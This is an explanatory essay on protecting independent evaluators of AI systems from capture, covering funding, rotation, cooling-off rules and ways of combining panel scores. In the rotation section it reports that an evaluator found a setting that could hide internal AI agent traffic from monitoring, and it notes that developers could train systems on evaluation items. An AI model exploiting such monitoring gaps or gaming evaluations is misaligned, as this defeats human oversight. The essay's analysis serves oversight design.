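The repeat checks would be the easiest part for AI evaluators to copy. If a second reviewer scores a random fifth of the items, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten inflated scores will be checked (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). But a college can measure smoke again with the same equipment, whereas two honest experts may disagree about an AI system's answer. One mismatch would therefore prove little, and the organisation would have to look for a pattern of mismatches.

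Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all licensed to do the same standard job. Evaluators of advanced AI systems are few and specialised, so a biosecurity group can't replace a team that studies deception. Gujarat's regulator could also order plants to admit their auditors and cut off the electricity of plants that broke the rules, but AI developers mostly admit evaluators by choice.

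### A pooled fund for AI assessment

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites. Charities could also contribute to the fund.

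Such a fund would weaken the link between a harsh report and the assessor's next contract. In the earlier example of a yearly contract, a harsh report cost the assessor two years' fees on average. If a fund decided on renewal regardless of the findings, that expected loss would disappear. But the assessor's staff could still own shares in the developer or hope for jobs there.

An independent non-profit would control the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, to bring the founders together and provide the first money. They point to the existing AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first. The new fund's independence would therefore depend heavily on who appointed its board and whether companies could stop paying. If one developer supplied 40%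 of the money, its threat to stop paying could influence the board even if nobody mentioned a particular report.

Gujarat's approach leaves less room for that kind of pressure. Duflo and colleagues recommended that the regulator charge the plants and treat failure to pay as an offence. An AI fund could have similar protection if a law set the contributions. It could also draw assessors at random from those qualified for a job, which would give its managers less power than the proposal does. Someone would still have to decide who was qualified, and a board captured by developers could write the criteria to favour the developers' preferred assessors.

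Paying assessors from a fund also doesn't give them access to a developer's systems. METR, which takes no fees from developers, still needs their permission to study unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected way to report interference and for sanctions against companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could publicise a developer's refusal to give access, but only a government could compel it.

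## Rotating reviewers

A common fund can pay reviewers regardless of what they find, but people who spend years with one developer may still come to see its risks the way its staff do. Rotation, or replacing reviewers on a schedule, is a way to prevent that familiarity from making them lenient. It can also stop an evaluation organisation from relying on the same client indefinitely. Nobody yet knows how well rotation works in AI evaluation, because the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI began only in autumn 2026. Auditors and nuclear inspectors have used it for much longer, with mixed results.

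### New people, new organisations and staggered terms

An evaluation organisation can keep a client but replace the reviewers assigned to it. This breaks up friendships between reviewers and the developer's staff, but the organisation still has an incentive to please the developer to avoid losing it as a client. Replacing the organisation deals with both problems but loses most of what the old one had learned.

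With staggered terms, only some reviewers leave at a time, so those who remain can teach the newcomers, but they can also pass on bad habits. If four members of a panel of six have grown lenient, the two who join may well mistake that leniency for the normal standard.

A limit on how long an organisation can serve makes its next contract less valuable. In the earlier example of a yearly contract, a harsh report cost the evaluator two years' fees on average. With a five-year limit, the same report would cost about 0.7 years' fees in the first year and 0.2 in the fourth. In the fifth year it would cost nothing, because the evaluator would have no renewal to lose.

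Term limits don't increase the number of clients available to evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often become concerned when one client supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, and that AI evaluators may struggle to stay below this because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator with three clients that pay equal fees gets a third of its income from each, even if it changes clients often.

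### Cooling-off periods

Rotation does little about reviewers who hope to work for the developer later. It may even make the problem worse, since someone whose term is ending needs another job. Cooling-off periods deal with this by making reviewers wait before they can take a job with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites two American precedents. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

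Charnock and colleagues would also consider a waiting period before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors. This is mainly to protect trade secrets, but it would also reduce any temptation to impress a rival with a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors, so that people who leave a developer can't immediately audit it.

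A one-year wait postpones the reward for leniency and may not reduce it much. If a developer would pay a reviewer $200,000 a year more than their present job, and the reviewer would stay for five years with or without the wait, the move is still worth an extra $1 million. The wait deters leniency more if the offer might disappear before the year is up, which is quite likely in a field that changes this quickly. A longer wait would deter more people, but it would also restrict careers and make evaluators harder to recruit, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

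Enforcement could be difficult too. Federal law backs the rules for auditors and bank examiners, but an AI evaluator would probably have to rely on a contract. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most clauses that stop people from taking a new job.

American audit law avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm. If someone from the audit team becomes a company's finance chief, the firm can't audit that company for a year. Copying that rule in AI would be risky while evaluation is voluntary, because a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its staff.

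### What new reviewers have to learn

Charnock and colleagues present rotation as a way to reduce familiarity and capture when an evaluator works with the same developer repeatedly. They accept that new reviewers must learn the developer's systems from scratch, and that the evaluation organisation needs enough spare staff to replace the previous reviewers.

This drawback is larger because they also recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, since developers change their internal systems so often. Evaluators who stay can investigate an incident without a new agreement and check months later whether a repair still works. Part of that advantage is lost each time an evaluator rotates out.

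METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems illustrates the kind of knowledge at stake when reviewers rotate. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make traffic from Anthropic's internal AI agents look like something else, so most of it would probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But the evaluator found it within three weeks, so a capable newcomer with good access can evidently learn a lot quickly.

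Where an organisation can't spare enough people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who aren't embedded at the developer should periodically review the findings. These staff would have no friendships there to protect, and one person could check several teams. But they would still share their employer's interest in keeping the developer's goodwill.

Confidentiality could limit what a reviewer's colleagues can check. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't share what it receives with the rest of METR, so colleagues outside the team could question its reasoning but not examine much of the evidence. The developer could agree to let one or two of those colleagues see the evidence without joining the team.

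### Changing the audit partner

In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave the audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Before a 2002 law tightened the rules, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the American audit regulator to study what happens when a client's audit partner changes. They followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014 and found 3,852 partner changes, 62% of them compulsory. Their measures of audit quality included later corrections to the accounts and faults that inspectors found in the audits.

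On almost every measure, audit quality did not fall as audit partners stayed longer or improve when new ones arrived. The data were good enough to detect quite small effects, such as a yearly change of 0.07% of a company's total assets in accruals, the part of profit that depends on accounting estimates and timing. The exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes.

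Total audit hours rose in a new partner's first year while fees fell, and both trends reversed later in the term. At large clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the change. Reviewers of AI systems could do the same, although the outgoing reviewer might then pass on a bias as well as knowledge.

All these partners worked under the five-year limit, so this result does not show that rotation is useless. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, and that strict supervision in the United States may also help. Results for partners who stayed for 15 years could be quite different.

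When audit partners left before their five years were up, their clients were more likely to have needed corrections to the previous year's accounts, but only if the departure had no ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion. Audit firms seem to sometimes remove partners after poor work, which may protect quality better than waiting for the scheduled rotation.

*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* also found no clear benefit from a new partner's fresh perspective. It found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious error after a mandatory rotation, particularly if the audit firm was still fairly new to the client. An AI evaluation organisation that has just started reviewing a developer's systems should therefore probably avoid replacing its reviewers soon afterwards.

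### Changing the audit firm

American law doesn't require companies to change audit firms. Congress asked its audit office, GAO, to study the idea, and Lennox reports in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that GAO concluded in 2003 that compulsory changes might not be the most efficient way to improve independence. GAO worried mainly about the cost and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge. The European Union later added compulsory changes of firm to its existing rules on partners, according to Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*.

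Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it offers the longest record. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year, though they did not appear to work less hard.

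Audited earnings were of lower quality in an auditor's first three years than later in the auditor's term. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation.

Inexperience may explain those weak early years, but so may auditors' desire to be reappointed. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) explain in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that Italian companies appointed auditors for three years and could renew the appointment twice. The researchers expected auditors to be more lenient in the first two terms, when they could still be reappointed, and stricter in the last.

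The middle term could help show whether inexperience or the wish for reappointment is the problem. If it is inexperience, quality should improve by the fourth year, whereas the wish for reappointment would last until the seventh. If it is the wish for reappointment, that would be a reason to offer AI evaluators one long contract instead of several short ones.

Other studies of Italy have had different results. Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2015) describe the earlier evidence as inconsistent, and cite a study of clients of the four largest audit firms that found no significant link between changing firms and audit quality. Some researchers have found an improvement after compulsory changes, with companies reporting profits more cautiously.

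The American data also include 431 cases in which a client changed audit firms. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls in their first year, possibly because they were looking at the client for the first time. But the regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' audits. American companies choose when to switch, so both results may be partly due to troubled companies switching more often.

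Italy added mandatory rotation of audit partners to its rules in 2006. *Empirical evidence*, a paper on the combined rules, points out that frequent rotation brings in more fresh eyes but gives each auditor less reason to learn about the client. An AI evaluator with only a year at a developer might likewise decide that it isn't worth building a tool to test the developer's monitoring system.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

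Embedded evaluators work more like resident nuclear inspectors than like auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978. It later planned to move them at least every five years, but delayed the moves because it feared that many inspectors would resign. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* examined the plan in the early 1980s.

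The fear of resignations had some basis. When the NRC first reassigned experienced regional inspectors to plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had been ordered to move or had reason to expect it. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training. The NRC estimated that a later move would leave each resident inspector about $7,700 out of pocket, so part of the problem was that the government paid too little towards moving costs. AI evaluators would not usually have to move house, but they could resign over other disruptions to their careers.

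Inspectors generally said they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. With a five-year limit, they would spend 20 to 40% of each posting still learning. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had seemed isolated, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems. Reviewers who leave an AI developer after a few months may never see such patterns.

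GAO concluded that the NRC should encourage moves without requiring them. It pointed to cheaper ways to protect inspectors' objectivity, which some regional offices already used:

- a new supervisor every three years
- monthly visits from supervisors
- occasional two-week assignments at another plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not found lost objectivity to be a significant problem, but the Government Accountability Office acknowledged that its methods of testing for the problem were limited. Canada's regulator had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and said it knew of no potential case of lost objectivity. That is weak evidence, because a regulator that has grown too friendly with a plant might not notice the same fault in its inspectors.

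In 1986 the NRC's inspection manual told supervisors to check whether inspectors verified what the plant's owner told them and avoided language that was hostile to the owner or protective of it. These are sensible checks for an embedded evaluator too. But the manual also treated an inspector's support for the final decisions of NRC management as a good sign. If the managers had been captured, an honest inspector who disagreed with them could have looked biased.

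The NRC kept rotating its inspectors, and by 2022 it let them stay at a plant for up to seven years (NRC, 2022). It also required them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff and discouraged them from attending social events with plant employees. Charnock and colleagues note that the NRC stations at least two inspectors at each plant, so one can stay when the other leaves.

The evidence from auditing and nuclear inspection favours fairly long terms, a gradual handover and some outside supervision. It gives little support to replacing a whole team every few months. Terms for AI evaluators might need to be shorter than five years because AI systems change faster than nuclear plants, but this also makes recent knowledge more valuable.

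### How many reviewers rotation needs

An organisation can calculate how many eligible people it needs:

people needed = reviewers per round × (rounds served + rounds sat out) ÷ rounds served

If six reviewers score each round and then sit out the next three, the organisation needs 6 × (1 + 3) = 24 people. Suppose its pool has 30 members but conflicts of interest exclude ten, leaving it four short. The organisation could have reviewers sit out only two rounds, which requires 18 people, or cut the panel to five, which requires all 20 and leaves nobody to replace a reviewer who falls ill.

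The organisation could also let each reviewer serve three rounds and then sit out three. This takes only 12 people, and the organisation can stagger the terms so that two of the six reviewers leave each round. However, reviewers then have more time to become familiar with the developer.

A reviewer pool needs spare members. If one in five eligible people is unavailable in any round, the organisation needs 30 eligible people to be reasonably sure of finding 24. If conflicts of interest also exclude a third of the pool, it would have to recruit 45. If two of the six seats require a biosecurity expert, eight of the 24 must also be biosecurity experts.

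Conflict rules therefore exclude people whom rotation needs. Charnock and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, prefer disclosing and managing past ties to excluding everyone who has them. If five of the ten excluded people had only old and minor ties, readmitting them would bring the pool to 25, one more than the original plan needs.

Reviewers who sit out one developer's rounds can score another's, so rotation need not leave them idle. This is simple for people who grade unlabelled answers but harder for embedded evaluators, because developers worry about their trade secrets.

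### Keeping scores comparable

A new panel may be harsher or more lenient than the old one. An inspector interviewed by GAO described the same problem in judging whether a plant was clean, and asked, "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" If a developer's system averaged 7.1 last year and this year's version averages 6.9 from a new panel, the averages alone aren't enough to tell whether the system got worse or the new reviewers are harsher.

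The solution is to have both panels score some of the same outputs, called anchor items. The organisation then subtracts the average difference between the panels:

shift = average of (new panel's score − old panel's score) over the anchor items

adjusted score = new panel's score − shift

Here is an example with five anchor items:

| Anchor item | Old panel | New panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
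| 1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The new panel is half a point harsher. This year's adjusted score is 6.9 − (−0.5) = 7.4, so the apparent fall of 0.2 points becomes a rise of 0.3.

The shift is only an estimate, and its standard error is:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of anchor items)

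In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.24, which gives a standard error of 0.11. With only five items, the 95% margin is about 0.3 points either way, so the rise of 0.3 could be due to chance, even before the analyst allows for noise in the 7.1 and the 6.9. If 20 anchor items showed the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 0.11. Six new reviewers would need to produce 120 extra scores to cover 20 items. At an hour per score, that is about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

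Adjusting the new panel's scores by a single number works only if the panel is equally harsh across the whole scale, so the anchor items should range from poor answers to excellent ones. Reviewers who have just seen much better systems may mark down anchor items from last year, which would make the panel look harsher than it is and push the adjusted scores too high. To reduce this risk, both panels can score a batch of current outputs at the changeover. The organisation should also hide the anchor items among the others and keep them from developers, who could otherwise train their systems on them.

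Embedded evaluators mostly write findings rather than scores, but the incoming and outgoing teams could each rate the seriousness of the same past incidents.

Anchor items can also reveal a bias in one panel. Suppose the new reviewers score developer A's anchor items 0.5 points lower than the old reviewers did, but other developers' anchor items only 0.1 points lower. If that difference is too large to be chance, the panels disagree about A in particular. The old panel may have favoured A, or the new one may be prejudiced against it, so the organisation should check both panels for ties to developers.

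Scores should not be corrected separately for each developer, because that would add 0.5 points to developer A's new scores and only 0.1 to everyone else's. If the old panel had favoured A, the correction would restore the favouritism that rotation had removed.

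## Balancing the pool and combining its scores

Anchor items can show that an old and a new panel disagree about a developer, but not which panel is right. To avoid relying on one group's judgement, an organisation can put people with different ties and opinions on the same panel and combine their scores so that no single group decides the result. Excluding everyone with a tie would be simpler, but it would often remove the people who know the most.

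Whether their knowledge is worth the bias depends partly on the size of the panel. If all the reviewers share the same bias and their noise is independent, then:

average squared error = bias² + noise² ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose a developer's former employees score its systems 0.8 points too high, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. Outsiders have no bias but understand the systems less well, so their noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging the scores of three former employees gives a mean squared error of 0.97, compared with 1.33 for three outsiders. With six reviewers, the figures are 0.81 and 0.67, so the outsiders do better. Adding reviewers reduces the noise but not the bias, so the former employees' knowledge helps most on very small panels. The outsiders' advantage would shrink if they all overlooked the same fault, because their errors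 would no longer be independent.

Nobody has measured this trade-off among people who score AI systems. The best evidence comes from medical research grants and academic promotions.

### Grant panels in the United States

The economist Danielle Li studied committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method in detail, though its estimates may differ from the published ones.

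Li counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so she needed a way to separate favour from merit. Each committee had permanent members, who served for four years and did most of the initial assessments, and temporary members with less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were tied to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent members.

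Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research they proposed, so she counted the citations that their papers on the same topic later received, using only papers published too soon for the grant to have affected them.

About 26% of the 93,558 applications won funding. Each additional tie to a permanent member raised an applicant's chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Li attributes 0.5 points of this to bias, which helped an applicant about as much as an extra quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have.

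The committees also judged applicants with ties to a permanent member more accurately. An extra 100 future citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points with such a tie and by 0.67 points without one. A tie could therefore hurt a weak proposal, because the reviewer knew enough to see its flaws.

Li then estimated which projects would have won if the committees had treated applicants with ties to their members like everyone else, without the bias or the extra knowledge. The funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The ties therefore brought a small net benefit, though in the published article she says only that expertise "weakly" outweighs bias. Differences between committees were much larger. In the worst quarter or so of committees, better proposals were less likely to win, perhaps because those committees had other aims,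 such as supporting new researchers.

Li's result doesn't justify letting a developer's shareholders score its systems. The NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, so Li mostly measured the effect of a shared research interest.

Her estimate also leaves out people who never apply. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li asking whether researchers who expect bias would put as much effort into their work or their applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her concern that a "clubby" field could discourage newcomers. A small AI developer might similarly refuse to let a panel full of its competitors' former employees test its system.

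### Academic promotions in Spain

Evidence on closer ties comes from Spain, where from 2002 to 2006 academics had to pass a national competition to become associate or full professors at public universities. Ministry officials used a drum of balls to draw each committee's seven members from the eligible professors in the field, so chance decided whether a candidate knew anyone on the committee.

Spanish law required professors to withdraw if they had a close personal connection with a candidate, but they rarely did. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012), a working paper on about 30,000 candidacies, reports that only 22 of the 832 professors drawn to judge their own doctoral students withdrew.

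Having a doctoral adviser or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 78%. With about ten candidates for each post, that would raise a 10% chance to nearly 18%. Having a colleague from the same university on the committee raised the chance of promotion by 35%, and a weak tie, such as a professor the candidate had met at a thesis defence, raised it by 19%.

Zinovyeva and Bagues then compared the research that successful candidates produced over the next five years. Those with a weak tie to a committee member did better than other promoted candidates, which suggests that the acquaintance had recognised their ability. Those with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had worse research records both before and after promotion. In the published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that bias outweighed information for these close ties.

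The advisers may have known about merits that don't appear in publications, such as a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains such a large advantage, because eligible evaluators said in a survey that publications mattered most for promotion.

*Promotion through Connections* (2017), a reanalysis by the economist Bramoullé and a co-author, used a different test that needs only data from the time of promotion. Committee members who know a candidate have information that isn't in the CV, so decisions about that candidate should look more random to an analyst who has only the CV. A favour makes promotion more likely however strong or weak the CV is. The reanalysis found evidence of both favours and extra information.

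The two studies suggest that AI evaluators should be stricter about personal ties than about shared expertise. Someone who has spent years on the same safety problem as a developer's staff could score that developer's safeguards. A former supervisor of those staff could explain the safeguards to the panel without scoring them. Neither study covers reviewers who would profit from the result. A shareholding, unlike an old collaboration, gives a reviewer no extra knowledge, so there is less reason to tolerate it.

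### Political balance

Evaluators who test whether AI systems are politically neutral must decide whose idea of neutrality to use. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used the public's. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked more than 10,000 Americans to compare the political slant of the answers, without naming the models.

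The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 ratings, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in almost every model's answers. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, perceived slant fell, especially among Republicans.

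This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the result as one party's complaint. But the researchers caution that people can see a slant in an accurate answer. If one party disputes a well-established fact, an answer that states it plainly may look partisan. A developer that trained its models only to lower these ratings might teach them to be vague about such facts.

The mix of raters can still change the size of a measured slant. Suppose Republicans rate a model's slant at 6 out of 10 and Democrats rate it at 2. A panel of 14 Democrats and six Republicans would give an average of 3.2, while an evenly split panel would give 4. The organisation can correct this without recruiting more Republicans by averaging the scores within each party and then averaging the two results, which also gives 4.

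That correction makes the result a little noisier, because each Republican now counts for more. The earlier formula for the effective number of donors also works for reviewers, with each reviewer's weight in place of a donor's share. It gives about 17 for these 20 people, so their combined score is about as noisy as one from 17 equally weighted reviewers.

### Forum AI and the case for quotas

Forum AI, the company with a public panel of experts, argues that evaluators should care more about how their reviewers think than how they vote. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company says it wants bipartisan representation but warns that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers. It looks for people who can present opposing arguments fairly, whatever their own politics.

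The pool should also include different kinds of expertise. On a disputed military strike, a former policymaker might understand the official signals, an investigative journalist might notice that a story's source has been disguised, and an academic might know the history. Most people can't judge whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations presents each side's best argument, which is a good reason not to rely on ordinary raters alone.

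Forum AI also relies on reputation as a safeguard. It names all its reviewers and argues that people who have spent decades building a public reputation would be harder to capture or pressure. Fear of losing that reputation should deter a reviewer from taking a bribe or defending an absurd answer, but it would do less to stop a small favour, such as giving an 8 instead of a 7.

Reputation can also encourage bias. A commentator with a loyal conservative or progressive audience may lose readers by praising an answer they dislike. Named experts also have employers, donors and investments. A think-tank scholar whose institute takes money from a developer could lose both reputation and salary over an unwelcome score. Forum AI doesn't explain in the essay how it handles such ties. It also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells its experts' judgement.

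The case for quotas is that outsiders can check them. A reader can count the Republicans and Democrats on a panel, or the former employees of each developer, but can't easily tell whether its members are dispassionate. The people who choose the panel may misjudge this too, since we tend to find those who share our assumptions more reasonable. A quota limits the damage if they do.

Some evidence suggests that a panel's composition affects the judgments of even trained scientists. Li (2011), in *Gender Bias in NIH Peer Review*, compared the rankings of over 45,000 applicants and found that women ranked half a percentile lower than men with similar qualifications and later performance. The bias was smaller on committees that included women. The effect is modest, and because it concerns sex rather than politics, it supports quotas for AI panels only by analogy. Experiments would give stronger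 evidence, but Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that researchers have done little causal work on peer review.

An organisation could use quotas as limits and follow Forum AI's advice within them. For example, it might allow no more than a third of a panel to come from one employer or political camp, then choose the best-qualified people who fit.

### Combining the scores

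Even a panel with reasonable limits can give one group too much influence if the organisation simply averages its scores, as the NIH does. Suppose nine reviewers score a system. Six of them come from six different employers and each give it a 6. The other three all come from a seventh employer and each give it a 9. The result depends on how the organisation combines the scores:

| Method | Result |
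|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 6.86 |
| Equal weight per employer | 6.43 |
| Median | 6.00 |
| Mean without the seventh employer | 6.00 |

If a rival's system scores 6.5 under every method, the choice of method determines which system comes first. The organisation should therefore choose the method before anyone sees the scores.

The median is the middle score when the organisation puts the scores in order. Here it is the fifth of nine, which is a 6, and it would still be 6 however high the three reviewers had scored. But the median protects the result this well only because the other six reviewers agree. If their scores were 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, their own median would be 6, and adding the three 9s would raise it to 7. The mean would also rise from 6 to 7.

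A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end, as freeski halfpipe judging did, barely helps against three reviewers who act together, because two of their 9s remain. Dropping three from each end would bring the result down to 6 but discard two-thirds of the scores.

The median and the trimmed mean can discard the most valuable score. If eight reviewers give a safeguard an 8 and the panel's only security specialist gives it a 2 after finding a serious flaw, both methods produce an 8. Safety evaluators should investigate an unusually low score before discarding it.

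The organisation gives employers equal weight by first averaging the scores within each employer, then averaging the results. The seventh employer then contributes one score of 9 instead of three, and the combined score is (6 × 6 + 9) ÷ 7 = 6.43. That employer's reviewers still affect the result, which is useful if they know something the others don't. If individual scores are equally noisy, the standard error is only about 8% higher than the plain mean's. The median's would be about 22% higher than the plain mean's if the noise follows a normal distribution. However, an employer could gain extra weight by sending staff through a subsidiary, and two employers with the same main donor may not be independent.

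Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a more elaborate rule. Users write notes on misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the software fits this model to the ratings:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

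The software infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to declare a party. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the model attributes the difference to viewpoint. Only the helpfulness term counts towards whether the note is displayed.

An organisation that evaluates AI could use the same idea. Suppose eight reviewers from one camp give an answer a 9 and two from another camp give it a 3. The mean is 7.8. If the camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, a shared score of 6 and an answer viewpoint of 3 fit all ten scores, because 6 + 3 = 9 and 6 − 3 = 3. The organisation would report 6, and the larger camp's size would not raise the result.

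X can estimate raters' viewpoints because it has a huge number of ratings. A panel of nine produces too few, so an AI evaluator would probably have to assign people to camps in advance. It could also require a minimum score from each camp, but this would give both camps a veto, and a group tied to a developer could then block any harsh finding about that developer.

Finally, the organisation can recalculate the mean without each employer's reviewers in turn, extending the earlier comparison of means with and without tied reviewers. Leaving out the seventh employer lowers the mean from 7 to 6, while leaving out any other raises it to about 7.13. Unlike the median, this test doesn't discard anyone's score.

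All these methods work best if reviewers submit their scores before they talk. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran a field experiment with 247 medical faculty members and found that some reviewers were more easily swayed by their peers, which can bias a panel's decisions. If three confident people persuade the other six to give a 9, every method in the table produces a 9. The organisation could collect scores before and after the discussion and publish both averages.

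### Where balancing fails

Balancing the pool requires categories, and people can reasonably disagree about them. A reviewer might be a former Google engineer who now works at a university on a grant from an investor in Anthropic. An organisation could count that person as an academic, as a Google alumnus or as part of the investor's network, and the choice would affect which seats were left to fill. Whoever defines the categories can therefore influence who sits on the panel without choosing the reviewers directly.

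Political categories are no easier to define. Hall points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the American order on "woke AI" came without guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a model's politics. A panel balanced between Republicans and Democrats could still consist entirely of people who support free trade. An organisation also cannot safely leave the sorting to AI. The models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning and correctly identified only 19.2% of "Far Left" and 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

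Reviewers can share leanings that don't correspond to any employer or party. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study of over 40,000 research abstracts, which found that academic selection committees favoured candidates whose research resembled their own, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications. The reviewers on an AI panel could come from nine employers and be evenly split politically, yet all have trained in the same method of testing models and overrate systems that do well on it.

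Expertise may also be unevenly spread. If 19 of the 20 people who understand a safeguard used to work for developers, weighting former employees and outsiders equally as groups would give the one outsider half the total weight. The combined score would then be only as reliable as one from fewer than four equally weighted reviewers, and a single mistake by the outsider could decide the outcome. Adding less qualified outsiders would make the panel look fairer but might make its scores worse. It may be better to publish the two groups' averages separately and explain that one rests on a single person.

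The hardest case is a captured majority. If five of nine reviewers inflate their scores to 9, the median is 9. Giving each employer equal weight would limit the damage if all five had the same employer, but not if each had a different one and all hoped to work for the developer. Leaving out one employer at a time would then change the result little, so it would look stable, and the four honest reviewers would look like the outliers.

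As with suspected collusion, the scores alone can't show which side is honest. The organisation could plant faults in a test system and see who finds them. If the majority keeps missing faults that the minority finds, the organisation has good reason to trust the minority, even though the minority would lose every vote.
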